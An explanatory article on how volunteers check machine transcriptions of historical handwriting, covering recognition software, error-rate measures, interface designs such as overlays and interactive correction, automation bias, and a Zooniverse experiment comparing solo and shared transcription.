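# How volunteers review machine transcriptions of handwriting, and whether the machine's reading biases their corrections

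## How volunteers and machines transcribe handwriting

In volunteer transcription, members of the public type out handwritten documents from photographs, usually on a website that shows the page next to a text box. Archives, libraries and science projects do this because they own far more paper than their staff could type, and because people can search and count typed text in ways they can't with a picture. By early 2025 the US National Archives had recruited thousands of volunteers for records from the colonial era to the twentieth century, according to *Gemini as Transcriber?*, an essay on documentary editing.

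Handwritten text recognition (HTR) is software that turns an image of handwriting into text. It is now good enough that many projects run it first and have people check the result. Historians at the University of Southampton used it on about 100,000 pages of English port books, which record ships, voyages and cargoes from 1565 onwards. In the university's *AI reads centuries-old handwriting to reveal Britain’s vast historic shipping trade* (2026), the lead researcher, Craig Lambert, says the work would otherwise have taken years, but that the output "still needed manual checking". Volunteers who do this checking read the machine's text and decide whether it is correct, instead of transcribing the page themselves.

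### Three ways of organising volunteers

Ben Brumfield's *Quality Control for Crowdsourced Transcription* (2012) lists nine methods that volunteer projects used to keep errors out. Most of them are variations on three arrangements.

Some projects have several people transcribe the same page independently, then use software to combine the results. Zooniverse, the largest platform for crowdsourced research, collects several transcriptions and looks for a majority reading. Its Old Weather project, in which volunteers copy entries from ships' logbooks, began with ten people per entry, but cut the number after the team found that three gave equally good results. Voting works much better for a ship's position or a temperature than for a letter. *A Decade of Reinventing Transcription on the Zooniverse Platform* (Van Hyning and Blickhan, 2024) explains that the software first has to work out which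 pieces of typing belong to the same line of the page, then compare lines that volunteers have spelled and punctuated a little differently.

For long prose, projects tend to keep one shared text that people edit in turn. FromThePage, the platform Brumfield built, lets anyone keep revising a page indefinitely and logs every change. He has seen someone correct a page two decades after the first version because they knew that "drugget" was a coarse cloth used to cover tobacco beds. Transcribe Bentham, which covers the manuscripts of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, locks a page once its staff judge it good enough. Its team told Brumfield that most pages had been worked on by only one volunteer before the staff check, because people preferred a fresh manuscript to one that someone else had half finished. The Newberry Library's *Newberry Transcribe*, a current project with letters and diaries,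 offers "Transcribe" and "Review" as separate tasks.

In the remaining arrangement, common for forms and index cards, two people type out the same record and software compares their versions. If they differ, a third person, the reconciler, checks the image and decides on the reading. At FamilySearch, a genealogy organisation, reconcilers are also volunteers. The system promotes them to the role after they make enough entries in a row that either matched their partner's or were upheld by a reconciler.

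Adding a machine transcription affects these arrangements differently. When two volunteers read the same handwriting without seeing each other's work, their agreement is evidence that the reading is correct. If both start from the same machine reading, they may agree only because both accepted it, and the software that compares their versions cannot detect this. In a shared text, the second volunteer was already correcting someone else's reading, so replacing the first volunteer with a machine changes the task less. It may still change the errors considerably, because machines and people misread in different ways.

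### How the software works

Software for reading print came before software for reading handwriting. Optical character recognition can treat each letter as a separate shape because a typeface repeats its shapes. Handwriting has no consistent font and its letters run together, so handwritten text recognition (HTR) systems of the past decade decipher a line at a time, as Nockels, Gooding and Terras (2024) describe in *The implications of handwritten text recognition for accessing the past at scale*.

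A recogniser for medieval English court rolls shows the steps well, since its makers, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition*, documented each of them:

1. A first neural network finds the baseline of every line of writing, the imaginary rule on which the letters sit.
2. The program cuts out a strip around each baseline, straightens it and evens out the contrast. The recogniser therefore always gets a long thin picture of one line.
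3. The recogniser works along the strip. For each narrow vertical slice it produces a score for every character it knows, plus a score for the start of a new character. Information also passes left and right along the line, which matters in a script where i, n and m are just one, two and three identical short strokes.
4. A decoder turns the scores into a string of letters. It can take the top score every time, or it can also consult a small table of which words tend to follow which.

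The recogniser learns letter shapes from examples, here 3,602 lines that specialists had typed out by hand. Two of the specialists estimated that fifteen lines took an hour or more to transcribe, plus another quarter of an hour to check. With the top-score decoder the program got 79% of words right, and the word table raised that to 82%. Zhang and colleagues then used Gemini 3 Pro, a general AI model from Google, to correct the finished text, which raised the figure to 88%. Gemini received only the text, not the image, so the whole gain came from what legal Latin usually looks like.

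General models can also do the entire transcription from the image. A vision-language model takes an image and a written instruction and answers in text. *Where the Readings Disagree* (Mattingly, 2026) explains that at each step the model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text and picks one. Those probabilities depend on both the image and the surrounding words, and the model was trained on an enormous amount of ordinary prose.

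In *The Writing Is on the Wall for Handwriting Recognition*, Cohen (2025) tested two programs on a letter that the mathematician George Boole wrote to his sister from Cork in December 1850. The programs were Transkribus, the most widely used HTR service for historical documents, and Gemini 3 Pro. Transkribus transcribed Boole's description of the local weather as "it is well with intervals of bright weather". Gemini produced "wet" instead of "well". The two words look similar in a scrawl, but only "wet" is likely in that sentence.

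The difference is one of degree, since the court-roll recogniser also has a small word table. But the more strongly software favours likely wording, the more often it will replace an unusual word on the page with a common one, producing a plausible error that nobody can spot without the image. In *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026) gave the same lines of eighteenth-century English print to a line recogniser and a general model. The general model made a little over half as many character errors, but it also regularised old spellings. Handwriting leaves more room for guessing, because its letters are less clear than printed ones.

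A line recogniser ties its text to a place on the page, whereas a general model often returns running text, so the person checking it has to find the matching place in the image. Active History's *The AI-Enabled Boom in Document Transcription* (2026) describes a newer model that gives coordinates for every word, so that a website can highlight each one on the image.

### What an error rate counts

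Character error rate is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct a text, divided by the number of characters in the correct text. Word error rate is the same calculation with whole words. Both require a trusted transcription to compare against, called a gold standard.

Boole's phrase "it is wet with intervals of bright weather" has 42 characters, including spaces, and eight words. Correcting "well" to "wet" takes two changes (deleting one l and changing the other to t), so the character error rate is 2/42, just under 5%. One word is wrong, so the word error rate is 1/8, or 12.5%. Either rate can go above 100% if the software invents text, because each deletion needed to remove that text counts as an error.

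People often want to convert one rate into the other. Suppose that words average 4.7 characters, about right for English, that the character error rate is 5%, and that errors fall independently, like rain. A word comes out right only if all its characters do:

0.95^4.7 ≈ 0.79

On this assumption, a transcription with 95% character accuracy has errors in 21% of its words, or about one in five. The same transcription therefore sounds much better when its accuracy is reported by character than by word.

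Real errors tend to cluster within words, though. The blog post *A Perfect Job is the New Very Good Job* (2025), a reply to Cohen, scored the Transkribus version of Boole's letter against a careful new transcription. About 95% of the characters and 88% of the words were right. If the character errors were independent, 21% of the words would be wrong. Only 12% were, because several errors often fell in the same word, which counts as one wrong word.

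Errors cluster because a smudge, a cramped line end or an unfamiliar surname spoils several neighbouring letters at once, while the clear words on either side are still read correctly. Boole's "go out to tea", for example, became "go out letter". Software that relies on likely wording adds to this clustering because its mistakes tend to replace whole words. Zhang and colleagues trained a second recogniser that was more prone to guessing. It got more characters wrong than their main one (6.9% against 6.0%) but fewer words (16.3% against 17.8%).

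Errors also cluster on certain pages. In the twenty court cases that Zhang and colleagues held back for testing, word error rates after Gemini's corrections ranged from 4% to 21%. The 12% average is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the page a volunteer is reviewing.

### How accurate the software is in 2026

On English handwriting of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, general models now come close to professional transcribers. Humphries (2026), in *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, reports results for Gemini 3 Pro on about 10,000 words of such records: a character error rate of 1.67% and a word error rate of 4.42%. Leaving out capitals and punctuation, which are often ambiguous in old documents, the rates drop to 0.69% and 1.33%. Expert transcription services, for comparison, guarantee about 1% of characters wrong on legible text. (The clustering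 shows here as well. Independent errors at 1.67% would spoil between 7% and 8% of words.)

Move away from English and the numbers get much worse. Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant (2026), in *METATR*, tested 16 systems on 453 images in 29 languages. These are the character error rates of the two best general models on some of the handwritten collections:

| Collection | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
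|---|---|---|
| English, mixed manuscripts (DIY History) | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| French personal writings, 1914–1918 | 5.4% | 12.3% |
| Norwegian letters and diaries, 19th–20th century | 8.3% | 10.2% |
| French parish and civil records, 1600–1800 | 10.2% | 13.0% |
| Dutch ship journals, 16th–18th century | 49.7% | 27.8% |
| German administrative records, 1470–1805 | 56.3% | 48.8% |

Each row is based on only a few pages, ten in most cases, so the decimals mean little, but a drop in accuracy from one wrong character in 25 to one in two is large enough to matter. The English row may also overstate the models' accuracy, because its pages come from DIY History, a University of Iowa volunteer project whose transcriptions are on the open web and could be in the models' training data. *A Perfect Job is the New Very Good Job* raises the same concern about Boole's letter, because the archive that holds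 it quotes parts of it online.

Gemini 3 Pro performed even worse on medieval Latin when given only the image. It got fewer than 30% of the words wrong in three of Zhang and colleagues' twenty test cases. In nine others it returned text that was nowhere in the manuscript, and in two it returned nothing.

All of these measurements are of models from late 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. Claude Fable 5 has the best result on fifteenth-century German manuscripts in the autumn 2026 tables of the RISE Humanities Data Benchmark, with 88.4 out of 100. That score combines character errors with a looser measure of similarity, so it doesn't mean that 11.6% of the characters were wrong. The later Fable 5.1 scored 84.1, so a newer version doesn't always read old handwriting better. Some of the latest progress is in checking transcriptions. *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (Humphries,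 November 2026) describes giving OpenAI's newest model an 8,002-row transcription of a merchant's daybook. Over a few hours, the model compared the transcription with 353 images, used the ledger's sums to find misread figures, and corrected them.

Specialised software has also improved. According to Humphries, the best of it gets about 20% of words wrong without extra training on the hand in question, and Cohen gives a similar figure. The reply to Cohen disputes this, and its own count of 12% on Boole's letter supports the objection, at least for an easy nineteenth-century hand. Transkribus has since released a general-purpose model that makes about 47% fewer character errors than its predecessor, according to *Introducing Text Titan II* (Prokop, 2026). So a project manager who last looked at HTR in 2024 should test it again on pages from their own collection.

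### When a person corrects the machine

The figures so far all measure how well a machine transcribes on its own. Other things can go wrong once a volunteer starts correcting its work, and Boole's "wet" can illustrate them.

Suppose a volunteer opens a machine draft (a full machine transcription used as the starting text) that has "well" where Boole wrote "wet". The volunteer might find the sentence acceptable and move on without checking that word in the image. This is automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output instead of checking it, so that its errors get through. Or the volunteer might check the image, intending to decide independently, but see the crossed t as two l's because they already have "well" in mind. This is anchoring, the influence of a first answer on a later judgment. Both lead to the same error, but they probably need different remedies, because telling people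 to look harder doesn't help someone who has already looked.

The miss rate is the share of the machine's errors that remain in the text after human review. If the draft of a page has twelve wrong words and the volunteer corrects nine, three remain and the miss rate is 25%. A false correction occurs when the volunteer changes a word the machine had read correctly, such as "wet" to "well". A more accurate machine leaves more chances for false corrections because more of the words in its draft are already right.

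Even experts who know a document well can miss errors in its transcription. The historian Dan Cohen, who wrote a book that grew out of this letter, called Gemini's transcription of it perfect, but it contained the phrase "occasionally [try]". *A Perfect Job is the New Very Good Job* points out that there is no extra word in the letter, only "occasionally" broken across two lines. Gemini had even put the word in brackets and added a note of doubt. Cohen was trying out a tool, not proofreading an edition, and a single slip doesn't show how often reviewers miss errors.

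A corrected transcription is better than the machine's own whenever the volunteer fixes more words than they spoil. That seems easy to achieve, although it gets harder as the machine improves and leaves fewer errors to fix. Whether the corrected text is also better than what the same volunteer would have typed from the image alone is harder to find out, because somebody has to transcribe the same pages both ways and score both versions against a gold standard.

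## Ways of showing volunteers a machine's reading

A project that has machine transcriptions of its pages must decide how much of that text volunteers see before they read the handwriting. It can show them nothing, give the machine's reading of a single word on request, lay the machine's text over the image, offer a full draft that they can accept or decline, or open every page with the draft already in the text box. A method from the Universitat Politècnica de València goes further and rewrites the rest of a line each time the volunteer corrects a word.

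If a volunteer skips a word while correcting a draft, the machine's reading stays in the text and looks just like a word that somebody has checked. A skipped word leaves a visible gap if the volunteer is working from a blank page or an overlay.

Nearly all the evidence comes from people working with machine readings of handwriting. However, much of it is users' comments, and the participants in the most detailed timed experiment were university colleagues rather than archive volunteers.

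### No machine text, or one word at a time

Some editors have chosen to keep transcribing from a blank page. According to *Gemini as Transcriber?*, before Gemini 3 appeared in November 2025, some documentary editing projects thought AI drafts were worth correcting, while others, including the Taylor-Fillmore project, still had historians and students type from the images. On a blank page, the machine's reading can't influence the volunteer's, but a volunteer who gets stuck has to leave a gap or ask somebody. Bastida (2024), in *AI-Assist in FromThePage*, gives the example of volunteers at the British National Archives helping each other decipher a name.

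Hiding the machine's text from volunteers doesn't quite guarantee that the final transcription is independent of it. *Multimodality, Interactivity, and Crowdsourcing for Document Transcription* (Granell, Romero and Martínez-Hinarejos, 2018) describes a system in which volunteers dictate lines of handwriting into a phone or tablet. The software adds the words of its current transcription to the language model it uses to recognise the speech, then merges the result with that transcription. If the machine has "well" where the volunteer says "wet", the software is therefore a little more likely to turn the recording into "well" too, even though the volunteer read the page independently.

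Volunteers can transcribe from the image and ask the machine to suggest a word only when they need help. Bastida's example is the 1883 diary of Emily Creaghe, held in New South Wales. The transcriber reaches a word that makes no sense, zooms in on it and asks for help, and the machine suggests "station", the Australian term for a ranch. This is a good use of a machine because someone who doesn't know the term might stare at the word for a long time, but can easily check the suggestion against the strokes.

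Volunteers still read the rest of the page themselves. They are less protected from the machine's influence on the word they ask about, because people ask about words they can't read and so have little reading of their own to compare with the answer. The machine may also struggle with a word that a person can't read, but not always. FromThePage has seen Transkribus cope well with pages where ink shows through from the other side, which its volunteers struggled to decipher.

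### Text laid over the image

FromThePage's overlay gives this kind of help on a whole page. The platform sends the page image to Transkribus, which returns each word with the coordinates of its box. When the volunteer clicks "AI Assist", the website displays the words over the image at those positions. The words scale and move with the image as the volunteer zooms and pans. FromThePage's introduction to the feature suggests using it to work out hard words and explains how to lock the image and copy words or phrases into the transcription.

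The overlay depends on those coordinates. FromThePage (2025) reports that it held off on using general AI models for a long time because it couldn't easily get word positions from them. When it did add Gemini, it offered a draft without an overlay. A project that wants volunteers to see each suggestion beside the strokes it came from may therefore have to choose software that provides word positions, even if another program makes fewer errors.

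Volunteers use the overlay differently depending on how well they read old handwriting. In an interview with Transkribus, FromThePage's co-founder Sara Brumfield said that experienced genealogists often find it annoying and turn it on only when they want a second opinion on a word. Undergraduates who aren't fluent in cursive like having it. The genealogists have usually tried to read the word before they see the machine's reading, so they use the overlay as a suggestion. A student who turns it on at the start sees clear type on top of unclear handwriting, and could copy the type.

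Even then, the student has to write out every word, which gives them some chance to notice that it doesn't match. Copying and pasting a phrase removes most of that chance.

### Drafts that volunteers can decline

A full draft saves the copying. FromThePage's version began as a second button, "AI Text", which put the Transkribus reading into the text box for the volunteer to edit. Bastida sets out three principles that the company adopted for this and its other AI features, and FromThePage (2026) still lists them:

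- **Optional.** Volunteers choose whether to bring the machine text in, and FromThePage doesn't run AI on a collection without permission.
- **Transparent.** The site flags and logs each use of AI in a transcription. An extra tab on the page shows what the model produced and the reasoning it returned.
- **Tentative.** Machine text should look unfinished, so that people feel free to change it. The 2024 version opened with a warning that the volunteer had to delete, and put a puzzled-face emoji in place of doubtful words.

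The third principle came from an experiment in which FromThePage's founders asked ChatGPT to correct the errors in a Transkribus transcription, giving it the text but not the image. The result read well, but they described it as "plausible but wrong" and decided never to show such corrections to volunteers. They preferred the raw transcription because its errors were obvious.

By August 2026, FromThePage's main AI feature was a draft from Gemini 3, which reads the image itself and makes far fewer errors than the software of 2024. But such a draft also looks finished. It contains less nonsense that would send a volunteer back to the image, so FromThePage has to rely more on the labels around the text to make the draft seem tentative.

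The extra tab also gives character and word error rates for the machine text, measured against the version people have edited. These rates can be too low when the volunteer started from the machine's draft, because any error they missed is in both versions and counts as correct.

The first testers Bastida reports on, a group of honours students, preferred having an optional draft. They liked being able to decide whether to use it, and it helped them understand a letter before they transcribed it. Knowing what a letter is about makes the handwriting easier to read, but an incorrect draft can mislead volunteers about the subject. Experienced volunteers working on the Cameron family papers at the University of North Carolina gave mixed comments. One preferred to transcribe manually because it was more of a challenge. Another felt less lost at difficult words and more relaxed about not deciphering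 them. These comments don't show whether the finished transcriptions were more accurate.

Making the draft optional protects volunteers who want to read for themselves, but it does less for those who request one because they find the handwriting hard. Sara Brumfield warns that people who doubt their ability to read old handwriting can easily trust the machine more than themselves. So the volunteers most likely to choose a draft may also be the least able to correct it. A project could ask newcomers to transcribe a few pages unaided before offering them drafts, though that would withhold help from the people who need it most.

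### Drafts on every page

With a compulsory draft, the page opens with the machine's text already in the box. Volunteers who get stuck on any word can see a possible reading without asking for one. Those who want to read independently have to read each line of the image before looking at the machine's text, and a project manager can't tell from the finished transcription whether they did.

In 2024 FromThePage was testing whether to start everyone with machine text or make it optional, and it chose to make it optional. One argument for starting from a draft, though, is that some pages never attract anyone willing to type them. FromThePage's *How Good HTR is Changing What & How We're Transcribing* (2026) gives account books as the main example. Volunteers avoid them, partly because somebody has to lay out the columns as a table. Once Gemini has done that, people will review the result and correct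 "the interesting bits", such as what the customers bought. Many people also avoid blurry microfilm, which Gemini transcribes very well. In September 2026 FromThePage extended its drafts to official forms, including tax rolls and death certificates.

Without a machine draft to correct, those pages would often not be transcribed at all, so losing an independent reading matters less. But if volunteers looking for "the interesting bits" check mainly the goods and the names, the machine's prices may go into the database largely uncorrected, which is a slight concern for anyone who plans to add them up.

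Brumfield (2026), in *Botsitting and Moral Disengagement*, raises a related worry after spending ten days supervising AI programs that write software, which he found draining. He cites a survey of office workers in which heavy users of AI were 3.4 times as likely as light users to blame the tool when something went wrong. Volunteers differ from office workers because they can stop whenever they like, and Brumfield offers his worry as a question for other projects to help answer. But a volunteer who joined to read old letters may well lose interest in approving a computer's version of them, and a bored reviewer probably misses more errors.

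### A line that rewrites itself

The Valencia group wanted to make correction less tedious by having the software use each correction to improve its draft. They called their method computer-assisted transcription of text images, though it is also known as interactive-predictive transcription. The software drafts one line, and the volunteer reads from the left and corrects the first error. The software then keeps everything up to and including that correction fixed and searches again for a reading of the rest of the line.

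Leiva, Alabau and colleagues (2015), in *Context-aware Gestures for Mixed-Initiative Text Editing UIs*, give the rule for that search. Call the settled beginning p and a possible continuation s. The software picks the continuation ŝ that is most probable given the image of the line and the beginning:

ŝ = argmax_s P(s | image, p) = argmax_s P(image | p, s) × P(s | p)

"Argmax" means the s for which the quantity is largest. The second form follows from Bayes' rule, after dropping a divisor that is the same for every s. Its first factor measures how well the strokes in the image fit the beginning followed by this continuation, and its second measures how likely the continuation is as language, given the words before it.

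Their example is a line that reads "opposed the Government Bill which brought". It goes like this:

1. The recogniser produces "opposite this Comment Bill in that thought".
2. The volunteer changes "opposite" to "opposed". Now p is "opposed".
3. The recogniser searches again and produces the continuation "the Government Bill in that thought". Two more errors have gone without anyone touching them.
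4. The volunteer reads on, finds that "in" is wrong, and types "which". Now p is "opposed the Government Bill which".
5. The recogniser produces "brought", and the line is correct.

Correcting one word can repair the two after it because the recogniser combines how well a phrase fits the strokes with how likely it is to follow the words before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strokes fit "this Comment" one and a half times as well as "the Government". After "opposite", neither phrase is especially likely, so the recogniser goes by the image and gets it wrong. After the correction to "opposed", "the Government" might be fifty times as likely as "this Comment". Multiplying the two factors then favours "the Government" by about 33 to 1 (50 divided by 1.5). The corrected beginning also helps the software work out where in the image the next word starts.

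The volunteer typed two words. In an ordinary draft they would have had to replace five and delete one. (Leiva and colleagues count five errors in all, apparently treating "in that" as one.)

A later version let the volunteer point at an error before typing anything. *Improvements in the Computer Assisted Transcription System of Handwritten Text Images* (Romero, Toselli and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with a Spanish line containing "antiguos ciudadanos" (former citizens). The recogniser had produced "cuidadores" (carers). When the user clicked on that word, the software replaced it with "cortesanos" (courtiers), which was also wrong, so the user typed "ciudadanos". Later in the line, a single click on a wrong "el" led the software to correct the rest.

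Clicking through alternatives helps a stuck volunteer more than a fixed draft can. But "carers", "courtiers" and "citizens" could all fit in that sentence, and a volunteer who can't read the word is likely to stop at the first alternative that makes sense, which may not be the word on the page.

The method leaves less room for an independent reading than an ordinary draft does, because the machine's text is always in view and keeps changing. The software also treats any uncorrected words before a correction as approved. If the volunteer misses the error "opposite" and corrects "this" to "the", the software keeps "opposite the" as the beginning and fits the rest of the line to it. The missed error can then cause new errors later in the line, which doesn't happen in an ordinary draft.

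These programs used statistical models of letter shapes and short word sequences. Neural networks have since replaced such models, so the programs' error rates are out of date. The procedure does not depend on those models, however, and a general model that produces text one piece at a time could, in principle, also continue from a beginning that a volunteer has corrected.

### Savings in simulation

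Most published savings for this method come from simulations without any people. A program compares the recogniser's line with the correct transcription, fixes the first difference, lets the recogniser continue, and repeats until the line is right, counting the corrections. The saving is the reduction in corrections compared with fixing every error in the original draft.

The 2008 experiments used handwritten answers to a telephone company's survey and the nineteenth-century Spanish manuscript Cristo Salvador. *Interactive Predictive Transcription Engine P1* (Romero, Sánchez and Vidal, 2016) reports the same kind of experiment on a 1905 document from a learned society in Valencia and a mortgage register from Girona.

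| Handwriting | Errors in the draft, per 100 words | Corrections by the simulated user, per 100 words | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 25.3 | 22.7 | 10% |
| Cristo Salvador | 33.9 | 32.5 | 4% |
| Valencia society, 1905 | 55.7 | 45.8 | 18% |
| Girona mortgage register | 32.8 | 18.4 | 44% |

Letting the simulated user click on an error before typing raised the saving to 22% for the survey answers and 18% for Cristo Salvador. The researchers didn't count the click as extra work, since people have to click on a word anyway to change it.

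A simulated user never misses an error or changes a correct word to a wrong one. It also spends no time reading, which is most of a person's work when the handwriting is difficult. The percentages in the table therefore estimate how many corrections the method avoids, but not whether people finish sooner or produce better text.

### Thirteen people and two pages

Leiva, Romero and colleagues tested the method with people in *Evaluating an Interactive-Predictive Paradigm on Handwriting Transcription* (2011). Leiva's doctoral thesis, *Diverse Contributions to Implicit Human-Computer Interaction* (2012), gives a full account. Fourteen people from the researchers' computer science department volunteered, and thirteen finished. They were aged 28 to 61, and most knew something about transcribing handwriting, but none was an expert.

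Each of them transcribed the same two pages of Cristo Salvador twice, once by typing from the image and once with the interactive system. Because people get faster at a page they have already read, the researchers reversed the order. On page 45 everyone typed first and then used the interactive system, and on page 46 they did the opposite. These are the average times and the word error rates of the finished text:

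| | Page 45 | Page 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Typing from the image | 12.8 minutes, 12.8% (first attempt) | 9.4 minutes, 4.1% (second attempt) |
| Interactive system | 8.6 minutes, 7.0% (second attempt) | 12.0 minutes, 6.0% (first attempt) |

Having seen the page before affected the time much more than the choice of system did. The interactive system was 0.8 minutes faster on both first and second attempts. Overall, it took 10.3 minutes, compared with 11.1 for the other system, a 7% saving that could easily be chance (p = 0.75).

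The number of words that people had to enter fell from 98 per 100 words of text to 30. That is close to what the simulations had predicted for this manuscript, although the simulations were a poor guide to how long the work would take. Leiva concludes that the interactive system is more efficient, which is true only if efficiency means typing less.

The finished text had 6.5% of words wrong with the interactive system and 8.6% with typing, and again the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.99). The interactive system had a much lower error rate on first attempts (6.0% against 12.8%), but typing had a lower one on second attempts (4.1% against 7.0%). These last two comparisons are hard to interpret because each sets one page against the other, and page 45 may have been harder to transcribe.

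Error rates varied more than twice as much between people when they typed unaided as when they had the machine's text (a standard deviation of 8.2 points, against 3.7), and some participants couldn't read every line and left words out. The machine's text seems to have mainly helped the people who were struggling, though with only thirteen participants the evidence is weak.

The experiment also had no group correcting an ordinary draft, so it can't show whether rewriting the line is better than leaving it alone. Leiva made that comparison with machine translation, where people correct a computer's Spanish version of an English sentence. Ten colleagues took 67 seconds per sentence with the interactive version and 62 with an ordinary draft, and they found the interactive version less satisfactory. After the screen was simplified, fifteen language students took 55 seconds with the interactive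 version and 69 with the ordinary draft. Neither difference was statistically significant. Since the translation engine hadn't changed, the screen's design may matter about as much as the method behind it.

The students complained that the suggestions changed too often and that correcting one word sometimes replaced later words that had been right. These complaints would probably apply to handwriting too. A volunteer can't read ahead and rely on remembering which words were right, because an earlier correction may change them.

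The Valencia group later built the method into Transkribus. An expert who used it to correct fifty pages of the Girona register called it simple and faster than manual transcription, but wanted to see all the lines at once. In *Transcribing a 17th-century botanical manuscript*, Toselli, Leiva and colleagues (2018) applied interactive transcription to a book of 1,000 pages. Today's volunteer platforms mostly use plain drafts, which are easier to build. The software also makes fewer errors now, so a more sophisticated correction method would save less work.

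### When correcting is quicker than typing

Plain suggestions can save a lot of time on material that suits them. Wolf (2021), in *Speeding up Data Annotations for Handwritten Text Recognition*, had people transcribe handwritten animal names from the records of a memory test. The recogniser retrained on their transcriptions as they worked, and its suggestions cut the time they spent by more than half. Lists of animals are close to the most favourable case, because the entries are short and the vocabulary is small. Wolf also cites an experiment in which fairly accurate suggestions made people 20% faster at marking the names of people and places in typed text.

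Suggestions from a poor recogniser can take up more time than they save. Serrano, Giménez and colleagues (2014), in *Interactive Handwriting Recognition with Limited User Effort*, thought that correcting the machine drafts available at the time was "not clearly better" than typing from scratch. Leiva's thesis reports that experts generally refuse to correct a draft when it needs a lot of work. Neither source gives an error rate at which correcting a draft stops being worthwhile.

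Say that reading and typing a word from the image takes T seconds, checking a word of the draft against the image takes C seconds, and fixing a wrong word takes another F seconds. If a share w of the words is wrong, correcting the draft is quicker when

C + wF < T, or w < (T − C) / F

A page of Cristo Salvador has about 206 words, and Leiva's participants typed a page in 11.1 minutes, or roughly 3.2 seconds a word. The experiment didn't measure how long it takes to check or fix a word. If checking a word takes 2 seconds and fixing one takes another 5, correcting the machine's transcription takes as long as typing the page from scratch when 24% of the words are wrong, since (3.2 − 2)/5 = 0.24.

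Whether a draft saves time depends heavily on how carefully people check it. A volunteer who spends 2.8 seconds comparing each word with the image saves time only if fewer than 8% of the words are wrong, while one who glances at each word for one second saves time until 44% are wrong. Less careful volunteers save more time with any given draft, so a project that measures speed without counting the errors left in the text can mistake careless checking for a good draft.

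Leiva's experiment comes closest to measuring a break-even point. The 2008 recogniser got about a third of the words in that manuscript wrong, and people using the interactive system took about as long as people typing. An ordinary draft of the same quality would have needed slightly more corrections, so its break-even error rate would probably have been somewhat lower. That fits the middle of the range above, though the comparison rests on only thirteen people and two guessed numbers.

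By this standard, the best drafts of English letters, with 4% or 5% of words wrong, save time even for a careful checker, but drafts of the Dutch ship journals, with a quarter to a half of the characters wrong, don't. For the many collections in between, a manager can time a few volunteers on similar pages, some with the draft and some without, to see whether it saves time.

Bastida points out that subtle errors take much longer to find than obvious ones, so two drafts with the same error rate can take different amounts of work to correct. When a volunteer moves from a rough draft to a fluent one, w falls, but C should rise, because they can no longer find errors by looking for nonsense. If C falls as well, they have probably stopped looking at the image.

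## What volunteers do with a reading that is already there

The largest experiment on this question, run on Zooniverse in 2018, used readings from people rather than a machine. One group of volunteers could see what other volunteers had already typed, and another group worked alone. Blickhan, Krawczyk and colleagues report in *Individual vs. Collaborative Methods of Crowdsourced Transcription* that the group that could see earlier readings produced more accurate text and finished much sooner. Zooniverse then closed the solo version of the project.

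Showing volunteers a machine draft may help less than this result suggests, because some of the difference came from difficult lines that many people in the solo group didn't attempt, and some may have come from the software that merged the transcriptions.

### Abolitionists' letters, read alone or together

The letters belong to the Boston Public Library's Anti-Slavery Collection, which holds the correspondence of American abolitionists from the 1830s to the 1870s. Zooniverse loaded the same 2,173 letters into two versions of its website. Between 23 January and 1 September 2018, it divided its logged-in volunteers between the two versions, with 1,598 working alone and 1,543 able to see earlier readings.

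Both groups transcribed one line at a time, clicking at each end of the line and typing the words into a box. Volunteers in the solo version never saw anyone else's text, only a grey mark over lines that needed no more work. In the shared version, a red mark showed that somebody had already transcribed a line. Clicking on it opened a menu of earlier readings, and choosing one copied it into the text box, where the volunteer could edit it or submit it unchanged. This is similar to FromThePage's optional draft, because the earlier reading stays hidden until the volunteer asks for it.

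To compare the results, the team picked five letters at random, 19 pages in all, and had a specialist from the Massachusetts Historical Society transcribe them as a gold standard. Software merged each group's transcriptions into a single text for each page, and the team calculated character error rates, ignoring capitalization. The shared group was closer to the gold standard on 14 pages, the solo group on four, and they tied on one. On the four pages where the solo group did better, its error rate was lower by at most 1.4 percentage points.

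A matched-pairs t-test, which compares the two versions of each page, gave t = 2.184 with 18 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.021. That p-value fits a one-sided test, which checks only whether the shared group did better. The team had asked which method was better, so a two-sided test would have suited the question. It gives a p-value of about 0.042, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The sample is also effectively smaller than 19 pages, because the pages come from five letters. Pages of one letter share a writer, a pen and usually a layout, so a group that does badly on one page will probably do badly on that letter's other pages. Even if the groups were equally good, one or the other would do better on all five letters by chance one time in sixteen.

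### Where the difference came from

The solo group did far worse than the shared group on three of the 19 pages, and each of those pages had a problem other than how people read it.

One of the pages counted as better transcribed by the shared group had no solo transcription to compare, because the website had failed to link the page in the solo version. It is the second page of a letter from Anne Warren Weston, who added to the letter the next morning by writing sideways across the pages she had already filled.

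The other two are from a letter that Charles Fitch wrote in the margins of a printed circular against slavery. The merging software relied on lines of text being about the same height throughout the collection. On one of these pages the print was so small that the software combined many lines into one long string of nonsense. This scrambled both groups' transcriptions of the page and also the specialist's, which was the gold standard.

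Fitch's handwriting also gets smaller and more cramped towards the bottom of the page, and many solo volunteers didn't attempt those lines. The site retired a letter after 15 people had worked on it, whether or not they had finished, so some lines never got enough readings. Volunteers on an earlier Zooniverse project, Operation War Diary, also skipped parts of pages. On one page that Blickhan and colleagues show, people mostly transcribed dates, times and places, and many other entries had only one or two readings.

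In the shared version, a hesitant volunteer could start from the reading of someone who had already tried. A machine draft should help in the same way, since the software attempts every line it finds. This helps make the transcription more complete, but it doesn't necessarily help people read more accurately.

Blickhan and colleagues repeated the test without the three pages and got a stronger result (t = 3.102, p = 0.0036, again one-sided). Removing the pages with the largest gaps between the groups must have reduced the average gap, but the statistic rose because the remaining pages varied much less. The result is weaker if we only count the pages on which each group did better. The shared group led on 11 of the remaining 16 and the solo group on four, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time.

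The merging software may have favoured the shared group on ordinary pages too. In one example, four volunteers transcribed a line containing "I cannot think". Three typed "cannot" and one typed "can not". The software lined up the four versions word by word and produced "I cannot not think", which none of them had written. It kept the extra "not", though only one volunteer had typed it, because the team had found that dropping such words often removed ones that belonged in the text.

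Volunteers who copy an earlier reading submit identical text, which the software can merge without misaligning it. Some of the shared group's advantage may therefore come from more uniform typing. A project that keeps one text per page, as FromThePage does, has no merging step and wouldn't benefit from this uniformity.

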